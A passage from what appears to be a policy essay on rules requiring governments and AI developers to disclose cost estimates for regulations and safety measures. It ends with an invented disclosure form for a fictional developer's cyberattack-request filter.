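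Checks that run alongside the analysis, such as logging model runs or reporting a range of estimates, add little delay. A full outside review takes time, and in a real emergency a government can reasonably act first, but it should then have to publish its analysis by a fixed date. The Commission's 2026 plans keep a three-month limit for the most urgent cases, which will need better enforcement than it got in the farm case.

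Disclosure also costs money. If the audit rule's four possible results are equally likely, a government that adopts it without further information can expect to gain $10 million a year. A government that knew the true result would adopt the rule only if it produced a net gain, and could expect to gain $27.5 million. Spending $1 million on disclosure would therefore be worthwhile if it had even a 6 per cent chance of revealing the true result in time for a one-year decision. It would not be worthwhile for a rule with $500,000 at stake.

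Disclosure rules could expose trade secrets even if developers report costs as percentages instead of dollar amounts. A rival that collects enough percentages, for different products and request lengths, may work out how a safeguard is built. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish only industry totals, but this protects individual figures only if enough companies report. If only two developers report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Delaying publication by a year would make the figures less useful to rivals, but also to anyone debating a current bill.

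The hardest objection to disclosure rules is that they may reduce what anyone knows. An economist who expects every draft to become public may never calculate a number that would embarrass the minister, who then decides with worse advice. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) analysed the same problem for sellers in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*. If sellers must publish any test they run, some will choose not to test.

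Suppose again that the developer wants its costs to look high, that there is an even chance it has no estimate, and that outsiders cannot tell whether it does. If it may stay silent, legislators who hear nothing assume a cost of 41.4. A developer with an estimate publishes only when the figure is higher than that, so legislators assume 58.6 on average, which is 17.2 more than if it had no estimate. If it must publish whatever it finds, legislators assume 50 on average whether or not it makes an estimate, so it has no reason to pay for one.

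Regulators can require that estimates be made, as well as requiring disclosure of existing ones. They can also separate facts from advice. Publishing inputs, results and a list of model runs would leave officials free to argue in private about what to recommend, which protects candour better than releasing every email.

Some analysis will still move into unrecorded conversation. Labor Department managers had told staff not to document decisions on the tip rule, and a stricter law might make such orders more common. The law could also require a named official to certify that the published document includes every estimate they know of, penalize false certificates, and protect staff who report them. This would make hiding an estimate riskier, because several people usually know about it, but it can't expose an estimate known only to the people in one conversation.

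### A disclosure form for one safety measure

The form below uses invented numbers for an invented developer, Larkfield, and a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. The entries on earlier versions and estimates make it harder to withhold a result, and the entry on figures given elsewhere lets a reader compare what the company told different audiences. A regulator could use the same form for a rule by replacing the test results with the expected effects on firms and the public.

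| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety measure | Filter on all chat requests, from 1 May 2027 |
| Prepared by | Larkfield's finance and safety teams; no outside funding |
| Method fixed | 11 January 2027, before testing began; no changes since |
| Baseline | The old keyword filter would have stayed in use, at $2 million a year |
| First-year cost | $18 million (range $13–26 million) |
| Made up of | Computing $15 million (12–20); staff $4 million (3–5); sales lost to a one-week delay $1 million (0–3); minus $2 million for the old filter |
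| Computing as a share of running the model | 3.75% (3–5%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 120 of 200,000, or 0.06% (95% interval 0.05–0.07%), measured on new traffic after choosing the filter |
| Added wait for users | 0.2 seconds on average |
| Measured effect | Successful test attacks fell from 200 of 500 to 30 of 500 |
| Benefit in money | Not estimated; no reliable data link test attacks to real losses |
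| Break-even | The yearly chance of a $10 billion attack must fall by 0.18 percentage points (0.13–0.26) |
| Rejected alternatives | Keep the old filter: no added cost, 200 of 500 attacks succeed. Larger filter: $41 million (32–55), 20 of 500 succeed, but it adds 0.9 seconds |
| Other versions tested | Six in all; the other five refused 0.04–0.11% of harmless requests |
| Earlier cost estimates | $31 million in February and $22 million in March; both attached, with reasons for the changes |
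| Figures given elsewhere | State senate: "up to $26 million". Investors: "not material". Both rest on this estimate |
| Withheld | The list of phrases that trigger the filter, for security; the outside auditor has a copy |
| Model and data | Spreadsheet, run log and test results published; users' messages excluded |
| Next review | Actual costs and refusals by 1 June 2028, checked by the auditor |
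| Certified by | Chief financial officer, 20 April 2027: "I know of no other estimate of this filter's costs or effects" |
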